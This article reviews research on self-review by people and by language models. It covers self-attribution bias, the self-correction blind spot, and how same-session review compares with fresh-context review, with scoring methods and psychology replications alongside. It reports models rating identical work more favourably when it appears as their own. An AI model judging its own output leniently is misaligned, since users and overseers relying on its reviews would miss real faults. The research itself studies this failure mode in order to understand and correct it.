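# Reviewing your own finished work: evidence from people and language models that authors judge it worse than fresh reviewers

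## What is compared when authors review their own work

Self-review means checking one's own finished work. Writers proofread their drafts, engineers recheck their calculations, and people often ask a language model such as ChatGPT or Claude to check text or code it has just written. Many organisations give the check to someone else because they believe authors judge their own work badly. Researchers have tested this belief on both people and models, and their experiments differ a good deal in what they compare.

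In a typical case, a programmer asks a coding model to fix a bug. The model reads some files, tries an approach, abandons it, and produces a patch (a proposed change to the code). The programmer then asks in the same conversation whether the patch is correct. A colleague pastes the patch into a new conversation with a copy of the same model and asks the same question. Suppose the model approves the patch in the old conversation and finds a fault in the new one. This could be chance, since models do not answer identically every time. If it keeps happening, the cause must be something that differs between the two conversations, because the code and the model are the same in both.

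The *artifact* is the finished thing under review. Here it is the patch, but it could also be an essay, an answer, or an action such as sending an email. The model that wrote the patch is the *author*. In the old conversation, the programmer asks for a *same-session review*. The copy in the new conversation is a *fresh reviewer*, which did not see the work being made.

### Context, turns and sessions

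A language model's only memory of a conversation is the conversation's text. It answers using its weights, the numbers fixed by training, and its *context*, which consists of the instructions, the messages so far, any documents, and the output of any tools it has run. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes the context as a kind of working memory in its guide *Context windows*. Messages, called *turns*, alternate between the user and the model, and a tag on each shows which of them it came from. OpenAI's *Conversation state* describes the same alternation for that company's models.

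Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* explains that, by default, the software around the model resends the entire history with every request. So when the programmer asks about the patch, the model reads its earlier messages much as it would read any other text, except that the tags attribute them to it. These tags can be false because developers can write the model's earlier messages. A researcher can therefore plant a mistake in a conversation and attribute it to a model that never made it.

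A *session* is one conversation and its accumulated context. A new session lacks that history but still starts with some context. In Claude Code, a programming tool, the main session can start a subagent, a second model instance with its own context. The subagent receives a prompt but not the main session's conversation, unless it is a "fork", which inherits that conversation. For finished code, Anthropic's *Best practices* recommends a non-fork subagent as the reviewer, which is given the changed lines and the criteria but not the reasoning behind the change.

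Two reviews done in the same session as the original work can differ in how much of the original reasoning the reviewer can still see. Many models write out some reasoning before they answer, and whether it is still available a turn later depends on the model. Anthropic's interface keeps it by default for Claude Opus 4.5 and later Opus models and removes it for earlier ones.

### Same judge, same context, known authorship

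Reviewing your own work combines three conditions: the reviewer is the person or model that produced the work, has the process of producing it in mind, and knows whose work it is. A researcher can change any one of these without changing the other two.

The judge is the same when one person, or one set of weights, both writes and reviews, so the reviewer has the same gaps in knowledge as the author. If a model wrongly believes that a library function returns a sorted list, it will write a faulty patch and will probably approve it, whether the conversation is old or new. Mistakes that author and reviewer both make are *shared errors*. A new session does not help catch them, but a different model or a test that runs the code might. A researcher could vary only the judge by giving two models the same patch in identically worded new conversations.

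*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) varies the context alone, keeping the model's weights the same and changing how much of the history the reviewer gets. A user and a model produce an artifact in Session A, and the same model reviews it in Session B, which receives only the finished text. Song compares four conditions, in which the reviewer has the full history, the full history plus its own first review, only the original request and the artifact, or only the artifact. The reviewer that can see its own first review is making a *primed check*, a second judgement made after seeing the result of the first. The check would have been *independent* if the reviewer had judged before seeing that result.

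Removing the history may remove a source of bias, but it also removes information that a reviewer may need. Farrag (2026), in *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review*, gives the example of a developer who asks for pending chat commands to expire after 60 seconds and a design document that specifies five minutes. A reviewer with only the document can understand it perfectly and still endorse the wrong number. Farrag started every reviewer in a fresh session and either withheld the drafting conversation or supplied it as the reviewer's own earlier exchange. As Farrag acknowledges, supplying the conversation both gives the reviewer access to what was agreed and implies that the reviewer wrote the document.

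Authorship can be studied on its own, as a label attached to the work. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had ten models pick 20 story elements from a list of 200 and then score such selections. The researchers labelled each selection "your own selection" or "another language model", truthfully in half the conditions and falsely in the other half. The models had written none of the story elements, so prose style could not reveal who had made a selection.

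A model can also infer authorship from where the work appears in the conversation. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, distinguish explicit attribution, a sentence such as "you wrote this", from implicit attribution, where the patch is in an earlier turn tagged as the model's. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed an identical error in either the user's message or the model's own turn. This kind of cue falls between label and context. It doesn't include the history of how the work was produced, but it comes from the structure of the conversation rather than from a statement the model could weigh or doubt. The tag and the error's position in the conversation change together in Tsui's design, so Tsui makes claims about "conversational role", not authorship.

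Some comparisons change both the reviewer and the context. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, studied coding agents, models that work through a task by editing files and running commands. In some of their designs, the agent reviews its own work before finishing. In others, a different model, the critic, reviews the work in a fresh context and sends its findings back to the agent. A difference in results between these two kinds of design could come from the new reviewer or the new context. The critic designs, however, keep the same reviewer and vary what it sees, which is either the task and the changes alone or those plus the full record of what the agent did.

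The three are harder to separate in people. Nobody can delete an author's memory of writing an essay, so a researcher who wants a reader without that memory usually has to find someone else, who brings different knowledge and standards. Waiting a month may let the author's memory fade. Song points out that waiting makes no difference to a model, because a new session holds nothing of the old one whether a second or a year has passed, so any benefit must come from the missing text rather than from rest.

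### Scoring a review

Suppose 100 patches need review and 40 are faulty. When asked in the original sessions, the author flags 18 of the faulty patches and 3 of the sound ones. A fresh reviewer flags 30 of the faulty patches and 6 of the sound ones.

| | Author, same session | Fresh reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty patches flagged, of 40 | 18 | 30 |
| Sound patches flagged, of 60 | 3 | 6 |
| Recall | 0.45 | 0.75 |
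| Precision | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| F1 | 0.59 | 0.79 |

*Recall* is the share of real faults the reviewer finds, 30 out of 40 for the fresh reviewer. *Precision* is the share of reported faults that are real, 30 out of 36. *F1* is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), and it is low if either of them is low.

The author has slightly higher precision. A programmer who looks only at the flags would find the author's a little more trustworthy and would never see the 22 faulty patches that it missed. F1 is also a flawed measure, because a useless reviewer that flags all 100 patches has a recall of 1.0, a precision of 0.40 and an F1 of 0.57, which is almost the same as the author's.

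Precision also depends on how common faults are. If only 10 of the 100 patches were faulty and both reviewers still flagged the same proportions of faulty and sound work, precision would drop to about 0.45 for the fresh reviewer and 0.50 for the author. Experimenters who plant faults choose how many to plant, so their precision figures do not apply to ordinary work.

Studies often compare individual findings within a longer document. Song planted five errors in each of 30 artifacts and matched the reviewers' findings to them by line number and wording. A finding that matches no planted error lowers precision, even if it describes a real problem. Farrag planted nine defects in each of 47 design documents and likewise warns that unmatched findings may be real.

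### Leniency and poor discrimination

The author in the example reports 12 fewer faulty patches than the fresh reviewer. It may be more lenient, noticing the same signs of trouble but requiring stronger ones before it reports a fault. Or it may be worse at telling faulty patches from sound ones. Signal detection theory gives separate measures of leniency and of the ability to tell the two kinds of patch apart. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) applies the theory to models that audit other models' recommendations.

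The calculation needs the hit rate, which is the share of faulty patches flagged, and the false-alarm rate, the share of sound patches flagged. Write z(p) for the point on a standard bell curve that has a proportion p of the area below it. Then

- discrimination: d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)
- criterion: c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Psychologists use the same two formulas for human observers, for example in *The differential effect of chronological age and brain age on cognitive fatigue*. A higher d′ means the reviewer is better at telling good work from bad. A higher c means the reviewer demands more evidence before flagging anything. The fresh reviewer, with rates of 0.75 and 0.10, has a d′ of about 1.96 and a c of about 0.30. The author, with rates of 0.45 and 0.05, has a d′ of about 1.52 and a c of about 0.89, so the author is more lenient and less able to tell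 good patches from bad.

The programmer could reduce the leniency simply by telling the author to report doubtful cases too. If the author lowered its bar until it flagged 6 sound patches, as many as the fresh reviewer does, it would catch about 24 of the 40 faulty ones (assuming, as the formulas do, bell curves of equal width). That would recover half of the shortfall. Lowering the bar far enough to catch the other six would make the author flag more sound patches than the fresh reviewer does. Catching them without those extra false alarms requires changing what the reviewer sees, using a different reviewer, or getting outside evidence such as a test run.

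A plain accuracy score doesn't show any of this. The author judges 75 patches correctly, flagging 18 faulty ones and passing 57 sound ones. A very suspicious reviewer that flags 36 faulty patches and 21 sound ones also judges 75 correctly, but it needs the opposite advice. Chen and colleagues object to single accuracy scores for this reason, and Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, makes a similar complaint about the usual measures of whether a model's confidence matches its correctness.

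When reviewers give ratings instead of a yes or no, researchers can use the *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen good item gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen bad one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect. Medical researchers also use it for diagnostic tests, and according to *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers*, it does not depend on any one cut-off. The 100 patches form 2,400 pairs, each with one sound and one faulty patch. Under the bell-curve assumption, the fresh reviewer would rank about 92% of these pairs correctly and the author about 86%.

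If an author adds two points to every rating, the order of the patches and the AUROC stay the same, and a stricter cut-off corrects for the extra points. No cut-off can fully correct the ratings if the author adds points only to faulty patches, because that changes the order. A researcher needs good and bad artifacts in the same test to tell which has happened. Khullar and colleagues have both in their test of code correctness, where a test suite decides which patches work. Their test of code risk keeps only patches that contain a planted security hazard, so a researcher can use it to see that a reviewer has become more generous, but not whether the reviewer still tells dangerous code from safe code.

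### Own output and fixed samples

A review is *on-policy* when the model judges output it has just generated, and *off-policy* when it judges fixed output from elsewhere, such as another model or a person. This distinction is separate from how the output is labeled. For example, a researcher can paste one model's patch into another model's earlier turn, so that the second model reviews off-policy material labeled as its own.

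On-policy tests resemble actual use, where a coding model reviews the patch it wrote a minute ago, but they are harder to interpret. Each model makes different mistakes, so a strong author may leave only subtle ones, and a reviewer that misses a mistake may lack the knowledge to spot it. Tsui prefers planted errors for that reason. If a model corrects an error in the user's message but not the identical error in its own turn, it evidently has the knowledge to correct it, so the failure must have another cause. However, the planted text may not resemble what the model would write. Tests that use it could then miss an effect that depends on the model recognising its own output, and a developer who relied on those tests alone would overestimate the reviewer's reliability.

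Researchers often discuss these effects alongside *self-preference*, a different quantity, which means favouring one's own output when comparing or scoring outputs from different sources. *Self-Generated Text Recognition* (2026) measures self-preference in two ways. With pairs of responses, it measures how often a model picks its own over a competitor's. With single responses, it measures how often a model accepts its own as good enough and rejects those of others. The single-response score gives equal weight to own and foreign texts, so a model that accepts everything scores 0.5, the same as one that guesses.

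In either version, a model may rate its own text higher because that text is better. A strong model that scores every patch honestly will give its own patches higher marks than a weak model's. Chae and colleagues adjust for this statistically in the part of their study that uses no labels. They estimate how severe each judge is and how good each producer is, then look for any remaining bonus for the judge's own selections. Khullar and colleagues avoid the problem by keeping the artifact fixed and changing only how it reaches the reviewer. They use the term *self-attribution bias* for a more favourable rating of the same action when it appears as the model's own. If a model gives a patch 7 out of 10 when it appears in the user's message and 9 when it appears in the model's own earlier turn, the patch's quality cannot explain the extra two points, because the code is identical.

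## Why making something could distort the judgement of it

When a model rates identical code higher when it appears in the model's own turn, the difference must come from the reviewer or the context around the code. Psychologists have proposed several such causes for people, and most have a counterpart in models. These causes need different remedies, and a new conversation would fix only some of them.

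### Commitment

In 1957 the psychologist Leon Festinger proposed that holding inconsistent thoughts causes discomfort, which he called cognitive dissonance, and that people will change one of the thoughts to relieve it. A programmer who thinks "I am careful" and suspects "I have just written a broken patch" can relieve the discomfort by deciding that the patch is fine.

In the usual test of the theory, students write arguments for a policy they oppose, such as higher tuition fees, but don't review what they wrote. The experimenter reminds some of them that they may refuse and tells the others to carry on. The second group have the excuse that they were told to write, so the theory predicts that the first group will move further towards the view they argued for. A 1983 experiment by Croyle and Cooper, with ten students per condition, reported an effect of 2.40 standard deviations, which is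 very large for social psychology. Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, repeated it with 4,898 participants in 39 laboratories. The reminder made students feel freer to decline (6.50 against 4.44 on a nine-point scale) but had no detectable effect on their attitudes (−0.03 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.10 to 0.04).

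However, students who had argued for the policy had different attitudes to it afterwards from students who had written about something else. So writing the arguments seems to matter, though apparently not for the reason Festinger gave. Perhaps thinking up three arguments for something leaves people with more arguments for it in mind. That alone could make an author lenient, without any discomfort. But nobody asked the students whether their essays were any good, so this is only indirect evidence about reviewing.

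Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Kernels of Selfhood*, ran a similar test on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model wrote an essay for or against Vladimir Putin and then rated him, after being told to disregard the essay. Its ratings still shifted in the direction of the essay. One possible explanation is that praise already in the context makes further praise more likely, which Lehr and colleagues call a "context window effect". They argue that this can't fully explain the result, because the gap between ratings after positive and negative essays was wider when the prompt offered a free choice of essay (4.2 standard deviations against 3.2). The difference remained after adjusting for the quality of the essays.

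The researchers call GPT-4o's response to free choice humanlike. But free choice had no effect on the people in the replication, so GPT-4o's behaviour was closer to the textbook description of people than to the replication's results. The offer of a choice is also text in the model's context, so it could affect later ratings even if the model has no self to be consistent with.

Consistency need not involve discomfort. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) points to a theory of perception in which an observer who has chosen an answer stops tracking the alternatives and acts as if the answer were certain. This saves effort and simplifies planning, but makes the observer somewhat less accurate. An author who worked this way would review their patch assuming that its main idea was right.

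### Anchors, intentions and familiar wording

People can anchor on a number without being committed to it. In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described students who had five seconds to estimate 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1. Their median guess was 2,250, while the median for students who saw the same numbers in ascending order was 512. The right answer is 40,320. Presumably both groups multiplied the first few numbers and then adjusted too little from their own partial result. In another of the experiments, the anchor came from a wheel of fortune, so people can also anchor on numbers they didn't produce.

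If anchoring is the cause, it shouldn't matter who wrote the answer under review. A fresh reviewer who reads the answer before working out its own is also exposed to the anchor, and a new session removes only the other anchors in the history, such as earlier estimates and verdicts. Kumaran and colleagues have evidence that anchoring isn't the full explanation for models. The models they tested were more likely to keep an earlier answer when they could see it, but in a follow-up experiment this effect disappeared when the prompt credited the answer to another model.

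Authors also know what they meant. A writer who leaves out the word "not" may read the sentence as if it were there, and a programmer who intended to sort a list may read a function as sorting it. Omissions and ambiguities should be especially hard for authors to notice, because they fill in from memory what the page lacks. A model can fill them in from the plan and discussion earlier in the session, and relabelling the work would not remove either. But knowing the intention can also help a reviewer. In Farrag's example of the 60-second expiry that became five minutes, only a reviewer who knew what the developer had asked for could find the mistake.

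Familiarity could also distort an author's judgement. People tend to rate statements they have seen before as truer than new ones, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect, and authors have usually read their own sentences many times. A model's own wording is familiar in a different sense, because models tend to produce text they assign a high probability. If a model rates more probable text as better, a new session won't help, because the same weights will assign the same wording just as high a probability. A different model might assign it a lower one.

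### One's own choice as evidence

So far these are all accounts of bias, but it can be rational to trust something more because one chose it. Fleming and Daw (2017), in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, work this out for a person who must say whether dots on a screen are drifting left or right. In their model, the person has two noisy samples of evidence about the true direction *d*. The choice *a* depends on one sample, X_act, and is "right" whenever X_act is above zero. The person's later confidence depends on the other sample, X_conf, and on the choice itself:

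P(d | X_conf, a) ∝ P(d | X_conf) × P(a | X_conf, d)

The last term is the probability of making that choice if the true direction were *d*. It matters because the person may no longer have access to X_act, and then the choice is the only trace of it. In one simulation, Fleming and Daw set X_conf to exactly neutral, and confidence in the choice was still about 0.7 because choices like it are usually right. Similarly, an engineer who finds an old calculation and can't remember the reasoning has good reason to give the answer some credit.

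The model predicts that people who choose and then rate their confidence will be *less* confident on average than people who rate first, and better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. So it doesn't imply that authors will judge their own work leniently. In an anagram experiment by Siedlecka and colleagues, which Fleming and Daw found after making their simulations, people who chose first were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their average confidence was also lower, but not by a statistically significant amount. Making a choice can therefore improve a person's judgement of it, provided they have separate evidence to compare it with.

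The check fails completely without separate evidence. As the correlation between the two samples approaches 1 and their noise becomes equal, they become a single sample. The evidence that led to the choice then also supports it, so confidence never falls below 0.5 and the person detects no errors. This formally describes the shared errors in the patch example, where one false belief about a library function affects both the patch and the review. Changing the label or waiting a month would not correct that belief.

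### Counting the same evidence twice

The rational account works only if the judge knows how much the two sources of evidence overlap. Fleming and Daw show that mistaken beliefs about the noise in the samples, or about the correlation between them, can make a judge systematically overconfident or underconfident. The simplest such mistake is to treat one's own answer as independent evidence.

Suppose an author is 75% sure of an answer to a yes-or-no question, which is odds of 3 to 1. A witness who is right 75% of the time is three times as likely to support a right answer as a wrong one (0.75 ÷ 0.25). By Bayes' rule, the witness's support multiplies the odds by three:

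3 × 3 = 9, and 9 ÷ (9 + 1) = 90%

If the new evidence is the answer of a colleague who worked on the question separately, the author should be 90% sure. If it is the author's own finished answer, the author should still be 75% sure, having already counted the reasons behind it. An author who counts it as new evidence anyway will expect 10 out of 100 such answers to be wrong, when 25 will be. Rereading the answer and counting it once more would raise the author's odds to 27 to 1, or 96%.

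An author who has forgotten the reasons entirely starts from even odds, counts the answer once, and again reaches 75%. So an author can rely on either the answer or the reasons behind it, but counting both is a mistake.

The mistake also affects how the author responds to signs of trouble. Suppose the author rereads the answer and notices an odd line of a kind four times as common in wrong answers as in right ones. The odds that the answer is right should drop from 3 to 0.75, a probability of 43%, so the answer is probably wrong. An author who has counted the evidence twice goes from 9 to 2.25, a probability of 69%, and keeps the answer. However, if the author inflates the odds of every answer by the same factor, the answers stay in the same order, so this kind of double counting makes the author too lenient but no worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

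A model reviewing its own short factual answer usually has the same knowledge available as when it gave the answer, so seeing the answer should add very little. The answer can be more useful when the software has deleted the model's reasoning, because it may then be the only remaining result of a long calculation. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that models use visible answers as stand-ins for the evidence behind them. But an answer from another model of similar size should also be useful evidence, and when they supplied an answer labelled as coming from such a model, it had no detectable effect. That result doesn't fit well with a purely rational use of evidence.

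### How a model's output becomes its input

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. It converts the text so far into lists of numbers and passes them through a series of layers, where each position uses information from earlier ones. The model then gives a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the model again.

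Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 55% and "no" 45%, and the software happens to pick "no". The context now contains the "no" without any record of how close the probabilities were. In a new session the model would again give "yes" the higher probability, but in the old one it predicts what comes after a "no". If the user then asks for a review, the model generates its verdict as a continuation of the same text.

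Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, measured how much one such token can matter in 22 open-weight models. Armstrong inserted "Yes" or "No" as the model's answer to a question such as "Is chess a sport?" and then asked a different question about chess. Only that token differed between the two conversations, so it must have caused any difference in the second answer. The token moved the model's internal state along a direction that was largely the same across topics. When Armstrong removed this direction from a range of layers, at most 17% of the effect remained.

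A first "Yes" often made a second "Yes" less likely. In Qwen3-0.6B, a small model, it made a second "Yes" more likely for every pair of questions, but in Llama-3.1-8B it did so for only 19% of pairs. For another Qwen model, that share rose from 12% to 81% when the instructions described it as an assistant instead of a survey respondent. A model's earlier words do influence its later ones, but that isn't enough to predict that it will agree with itself. Armstrong also never asked the models to check their first answers.

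Longer answers give errors more chances to spread. In *From Architecture to Output* (2026), changing a fact the model had stated early on cut the share of answers with later errors from 92.5% to 48.1%. The test detected no difference between true and false replacement facts, so the drop doesn't show that the early mistake caused the later ones. The models mostly didn't know the relevant facts. Only one of 111 errors met the researchers' criteria for blaming the early statement, which required that the repair worked and that the model gave the right fact when asked separately. The other errors would probably have occurred in a new session too.

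### A mathematical theory of the blind spot

Tsui's experiments concern the *self-correction blind spot*, the share of errors that a model would correct in a user's message but leaves in its own. Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, try to derive it from the way errors travel through a model. They write h_t for the model's internal state at step t and J_t for the matrix that gives the effect of a small disturbance in one state on the next. Multiplying these matrices gives the effect over T steps:

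F_T = J_T × … × J_2 × J_1

The *spectral radius* of this product, ρ, is the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues. Applying F_T repeatedly makes disturbances die out if ρ is below 1 and makes some grow if ρ is above 1. According to the main theorem, a model has the blind spot if and only if ρ is at least 1. The argument is that a model's own error is a disturbance inside its state, and if that disturbance never fades, the model stays at least as confident in the wrong continuation as in the right one. A user's error arrives as fixed text, so the model can process it from an undisturbed state.

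The proof assumes that the matrices have bounded size, that F_T has a single largest eigenvalue, and that each state equals the previous one plus an update. The last assumption is doubtful for steps between tokens, because in a standard transformer, the design behind most language models, the additive updates run from layer to layer at one position. Each new token starts from its own numerical representation.

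A more serious problem is that the proof assumes the difference it is meant to explain. A model reads its own earlier words as fixed text, just as it reads anyone else's. In Tsui's tests the experimenter plants the error in both conditions, so neither error arose inside the model, yet the blind spot still appears. A growing disturbance is also not necessarily harder to detect, and might be easier.

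Petrova and Vejsiu also derive how strong a prompt such as "Wait" must be to trigger a correction. They measure its strength, κ, as the size of the change it makes to the internal state relative to the size of the state itself. Their theorem requires κ to be greater than (1 − ρ) ÷ (1 + ρ), but the calculation in their proof requires it to be smaller. When ρ is 1 or more, which is where they place the blind spot, the threshold is zero or negative and therefore uninformative, as they acknowledge. They check "Wait" against the threshold for ρ = 0.95, but under their main theorem there is no blind spot at that value.

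Their measurements fit a divide at ρ = 1 but give little reason to accept the theory. The two language models with ρ above 1 (1.31 and 1.22) had blind-spot rates of 64.2% and 61.5%, and the two with ρ below 1 (0.81 and 0.74) had rates of 9.8% and 7.4%. But developers also trained the two pairs differently, which alone could explain the gap. The reported prediction error of 3.2% comes from a straight line fitted to the measured rates, whereas the theorem predicts only whether a blind spot exists. The main comparison starts from a rate of 64.5%, Tsui's average for fourteen models, although the four models here average 35.7%.

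### What each explanation predicts

An experimenter can separate some of these explanations by changing one thing at a time. A new context could help because of commitment, intent or several other causes. If changing only the authorship label helps, commitment becomes much more likely, because anchors, intentions and wording stay the same. In the table, "new context" means the same judge sees only the request and the finished work, with no mention of who wrote it. The different judge sees the same history as the author, correctly labelled as someone else's. The delay column applies only to people, because waiting does nothing to a model.

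| Explanation | New context | Changed label | Delay | Different judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | Helps | Helps | Helps only if the author forgets having made the choice | Helps |
| Anchoring | Removes earlier estimates and verdicts, but not the answer itself | No help | Helps a little, until the author rereads the answer | No help, unless it works out its own answer first |
| Knowledge of intent | Helps, but may hide departures from what the user wanted | No help | Helps as memory fades | Little help, because the history reveals the intention |
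| Familiar wording | Little help for a model with the same weights | No help | Helps as memory fades | Helps if the wording is less familiar to it |
| Shared errors | No help | No help | No help, unless the author learns something | Helps if it has different gaps in its knowledge |
| Own answer counted twice | Helps | Helps if the judge gives the new author less credit | Helps, because forgotten reasons cannot count twice | Helps if it does not count both the author's reasons and the answer |
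| Growing internal error (spectral theory) | Helps | No help | Does not apply | Helps |

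## Experiments on people judging their own text, arguments and decisions

If authors review their own work poorly because the wording is familiar or they remember what they intended, they should do better once they have had time to forget. Proofreading is a good way to test this because a reader either finds a misprint or misses it. Arguments and business decisions are harder to score, but researchers can use them for other tests, by misleading people about who wrote an argument or randomly assigning responsibility for an investment.

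### Proofreading one's own essay

In a 1993 study, students spent 30 minutes writing an essay about student life and began proofreading 20 minutes later. The researchers compared how well the students proofread three texts: their own essay, another student's essay that was new to them, and another student's essay that they had already read in an error-free copy. One of the errors, "The best part of student like is socializing", would pass a simple spell-checker because "like" is a real word.

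The students found fewer errors in their own essays than in unfamiliar ones. Ordinary familiarity doesn't explain this, because they found more errors in the essays they had previewed than in the unfamiliar ones. From a second experiment, in which the wait was two weeks instead of 20 minutes, the researchers concluded that authors probably do badly because they know their text extremely well, not because of anything special about having written it.

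That can only be right if a little familiarity helps and a lot harms, which is plausible. Someone who has read a sentence once may notice that a word has changed, while someone who nearly knows it by heart may predict each word without looking at it closely. But after two weeks the students would also have forgotten some of what they had meant to say, so the delay can't separate the effect of familiar wording from the effect of knowing what they meant.

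Experiments published in 2005 varied how people became familiar with a text. In one, participants read an error-free passage and then either typed it out or wrote an essay using its information. In another, they made up sentences, judged whether sentences matched drawings, or simply typed sentences. All these activities made later proofreading faster. Typing and judging also made it more accurate, but composing didn't. In a third experiment, people felt they knew a text better if they had composed it than if they had typed or judged it. The researchers suggest that this stronger feeling of familiarity leads people to see what they expect. An author may therefore proofread quickly and confidently but find no more errors than a stranger would.

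A 2009 study by some of the same researchers found an advantage for authors. Participants proofread one passage of their own and one by somebody else, after a computer program had replaced some of the function words (small grammatical words such as "of" and "to") with other real words. The replacements stood out more in the participants' own writing. The results also suggested that substantially changing the look of the text could weaken this advantage by making the text less familiar. This is evidence against the common advice to proofread in a different font, at least when a co-author or an editing program has introduced the mistakes.

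Authors also did better in *Is Familiarity the All-Purpose Reading Tool?*, which used a simpler task. Readers searching for a particular letter often miss it in very common words such as "the". The 36 participants each wrote an essay, then searched for a target letter in their own essay and in another participant's. They missed fewer letters in their own.

Previewing a finished text helps people find misprints in it, but writing the text made proofreading worse in one experiment and better in another. The kind of word affected may matter, since replacing "life" with "like" changes a content word, while the 2009 program changed only grammatical words. The studies also differ in other ways.

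The author's advantage in the 2009 study may also depend on someone else having made the errors. An inserted word conflicts with the author's memory of the sentence, whereas a mistake the author made may match that memory. A student who thinks "principle" is the word for the head of a school will type it, remember typing it, and see nothing wrong. How well authors find swapped words is also weak evidence of how well they find missing steps or false claims.

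### Meeting one's own argument as a stranger's

Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016), in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, tested how people treat their own reasoning when they think it is someone else's. They used a trick called choice blindness, in which the experimenter secretly changes a person's earlier answer and sees whether the person notices. In a 2012 experiment with the same trick, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg asked people to rate their agreement with moral statements, then reversed some of the statements by sleight of hand. More than half of the participants often missed the switch, and they gave detailed arguments for the opposite of what they had first said.

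Trouche and colleagues applied the trick to logic problems. They recruited 237 people in the United States through an online job site and gave them five syllogisms, each with an unstated premise and five possible answers. Participants chose an answer to each and explained why. They then saw each problem again, with a reminder of their own answer alongside an answer and explanation supposedly from another participant. They could then change their answers.

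On the fourth problem, the reminder of participants' own answers was false. Those who had answered wrongly read that they had given the right answer, and those who had answered correctly read that they had given the most common wrong one. Their real answer and explanation were presented as another participant's. Afterwards the researchers described the trick, and 53% of participants said they had noticed it. Only about a third of those could identify the altered problem, so some of them probably hadn't noticed. The researchers still excluded everyone who said they had, to be confident that the remaining participants had mistaken their own argument for someone else's.

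Of the 108 people in this analysis, 56% rejected their own argument. The rejection rate was 66% for arguments supporting wrong answers and 41% for those supporting right answers. So people had become more critical, and their criticism was somewhat accurate.

This first experiment had no good measure of how critical people were when they wrote the arguments, so a second, with 174 people, first asked for a fast, intuitive answer. Participants then had to argue for that answer and could change it as they did so. Later, they saw their argument attributed to someone else. The table below shows the results on the altered problem for the 86 people who missed the trick. The last column gives the measure of discrimination, d′, calculated from these rates by counting a rejected wrong answer as a hit and a rejected right answer as a false alarm.

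| | Rejected when wrong | Rejected when right | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, own argument taken for a stranger's | 66% | 41% | 0.63 |
| Second experiment, while writing the argument | 20% | 24% | −0.13 |
| Second experiment, own argument taken for a stranger's | 69% | 43% | 0.68 |

While writing, people rarely changed their answers and were no more likely to drop a wrong one than a right one. The percentages imply that two of the 40 people who started with a wrong answer switched to the right one, while 11 of the 46 who started with the right answer abandoned it. A few minutes later, the same people could tell their good arguments from their bad ones, though not very well. By this measure, authors are more lenient and less able to tell good arguments from bad. Seeing the problem a second time doesn't explain the improvement, because people also saw it a second time when they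 wrote the argument, and their answers got slightly worse then.

However, besides changing the name on the argument, the trick convinces people that they hold a different view, so they read the argument as opponents. Trouche and colleagues acknowledge this and expect people to be just as uncritical of a stranger's argument if they agree with its conclusion. Earlier research on syllogisms supports this expectation. It found that people accept most arguments for conclusions they believe and are poor at telling which of them are valid. A colleague who already shares the author's view might therefore be no better a reviewer than the author, while someone who had worked on the problem separately and reached a different answer might be much better.

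People "rejected" an argument by keeping the answer they believed they had given, so some of the 56% may reflect attachment to that answer. Attachment can't explain why they rejected more wrong answers than right ones, but the layout of the problem might help explain it. At first they had to find the right answer among five. By the end they were in effect comparing two, one of which was always right. In the first experiment the share of right answers rose from 41% to 62%, but picking one of the two at random would have raised it to 50%.

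The results also come disproportionately from people who had reasoned badly and perhaps remembered little of their reasoning, because they were more likely to miss the trick. In the first experiment, 64% of those who had answered correctly said they noticed it, compared with 41% of those who had answered wrongly. An author reviewing important work the same afternoon would be much harder to fool.

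### Investing again after a bad choice

Judging a decision differs from judging an argument because a manager who admits that a project was a mistake may also have to stop it. In 1976 the organisational psychologist Barry Staw tested whether people who had chosen a failing project would put more money into it than people who had inherited it. *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection* (Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers, 2021) repeated the experiment with a Polish translation of Staw's scenario.

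In Staw's experiment, participants imagined that they were responsible for investment at a company whose income was falling. Some chose whether its consumer or its industrial products should get extra money, while others read that someone else had made the choice. Everyone then saw five years of results, in which the chosen products did either better or worse than the alternative, and divided a further $20 million between the two. People gave far more to failing products if they had chosen them, although who made the first choice shouldn't affect the division. Psychologists call this *escalation of commitment*.

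Białek and colleagues found no sign of Staw's effect. Their 365 participants gave more money to successful products than to failing ones (p = 0.018), but whether they had made the first choice had no detectable effect (p = 0.83), and neither did the combination of responsibility and failure (p = 0.70). The sample was about 1.5 times the size of Staw's and had an 80% chance of detecting a fairly small difference of 0.26 standard deviations.

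But unlike Staw, Białek and colleagues did not ask the people who made the first choice to write a short justification of it. They dropped this step because writing reasons could help people remember them and so confuse the result. The step may be the part of the experiment most relevant to self-review, because authors also work out reasons for their choices. In the large replication of the dissonance experiment, working out reasons seemed to matter more than free choice.

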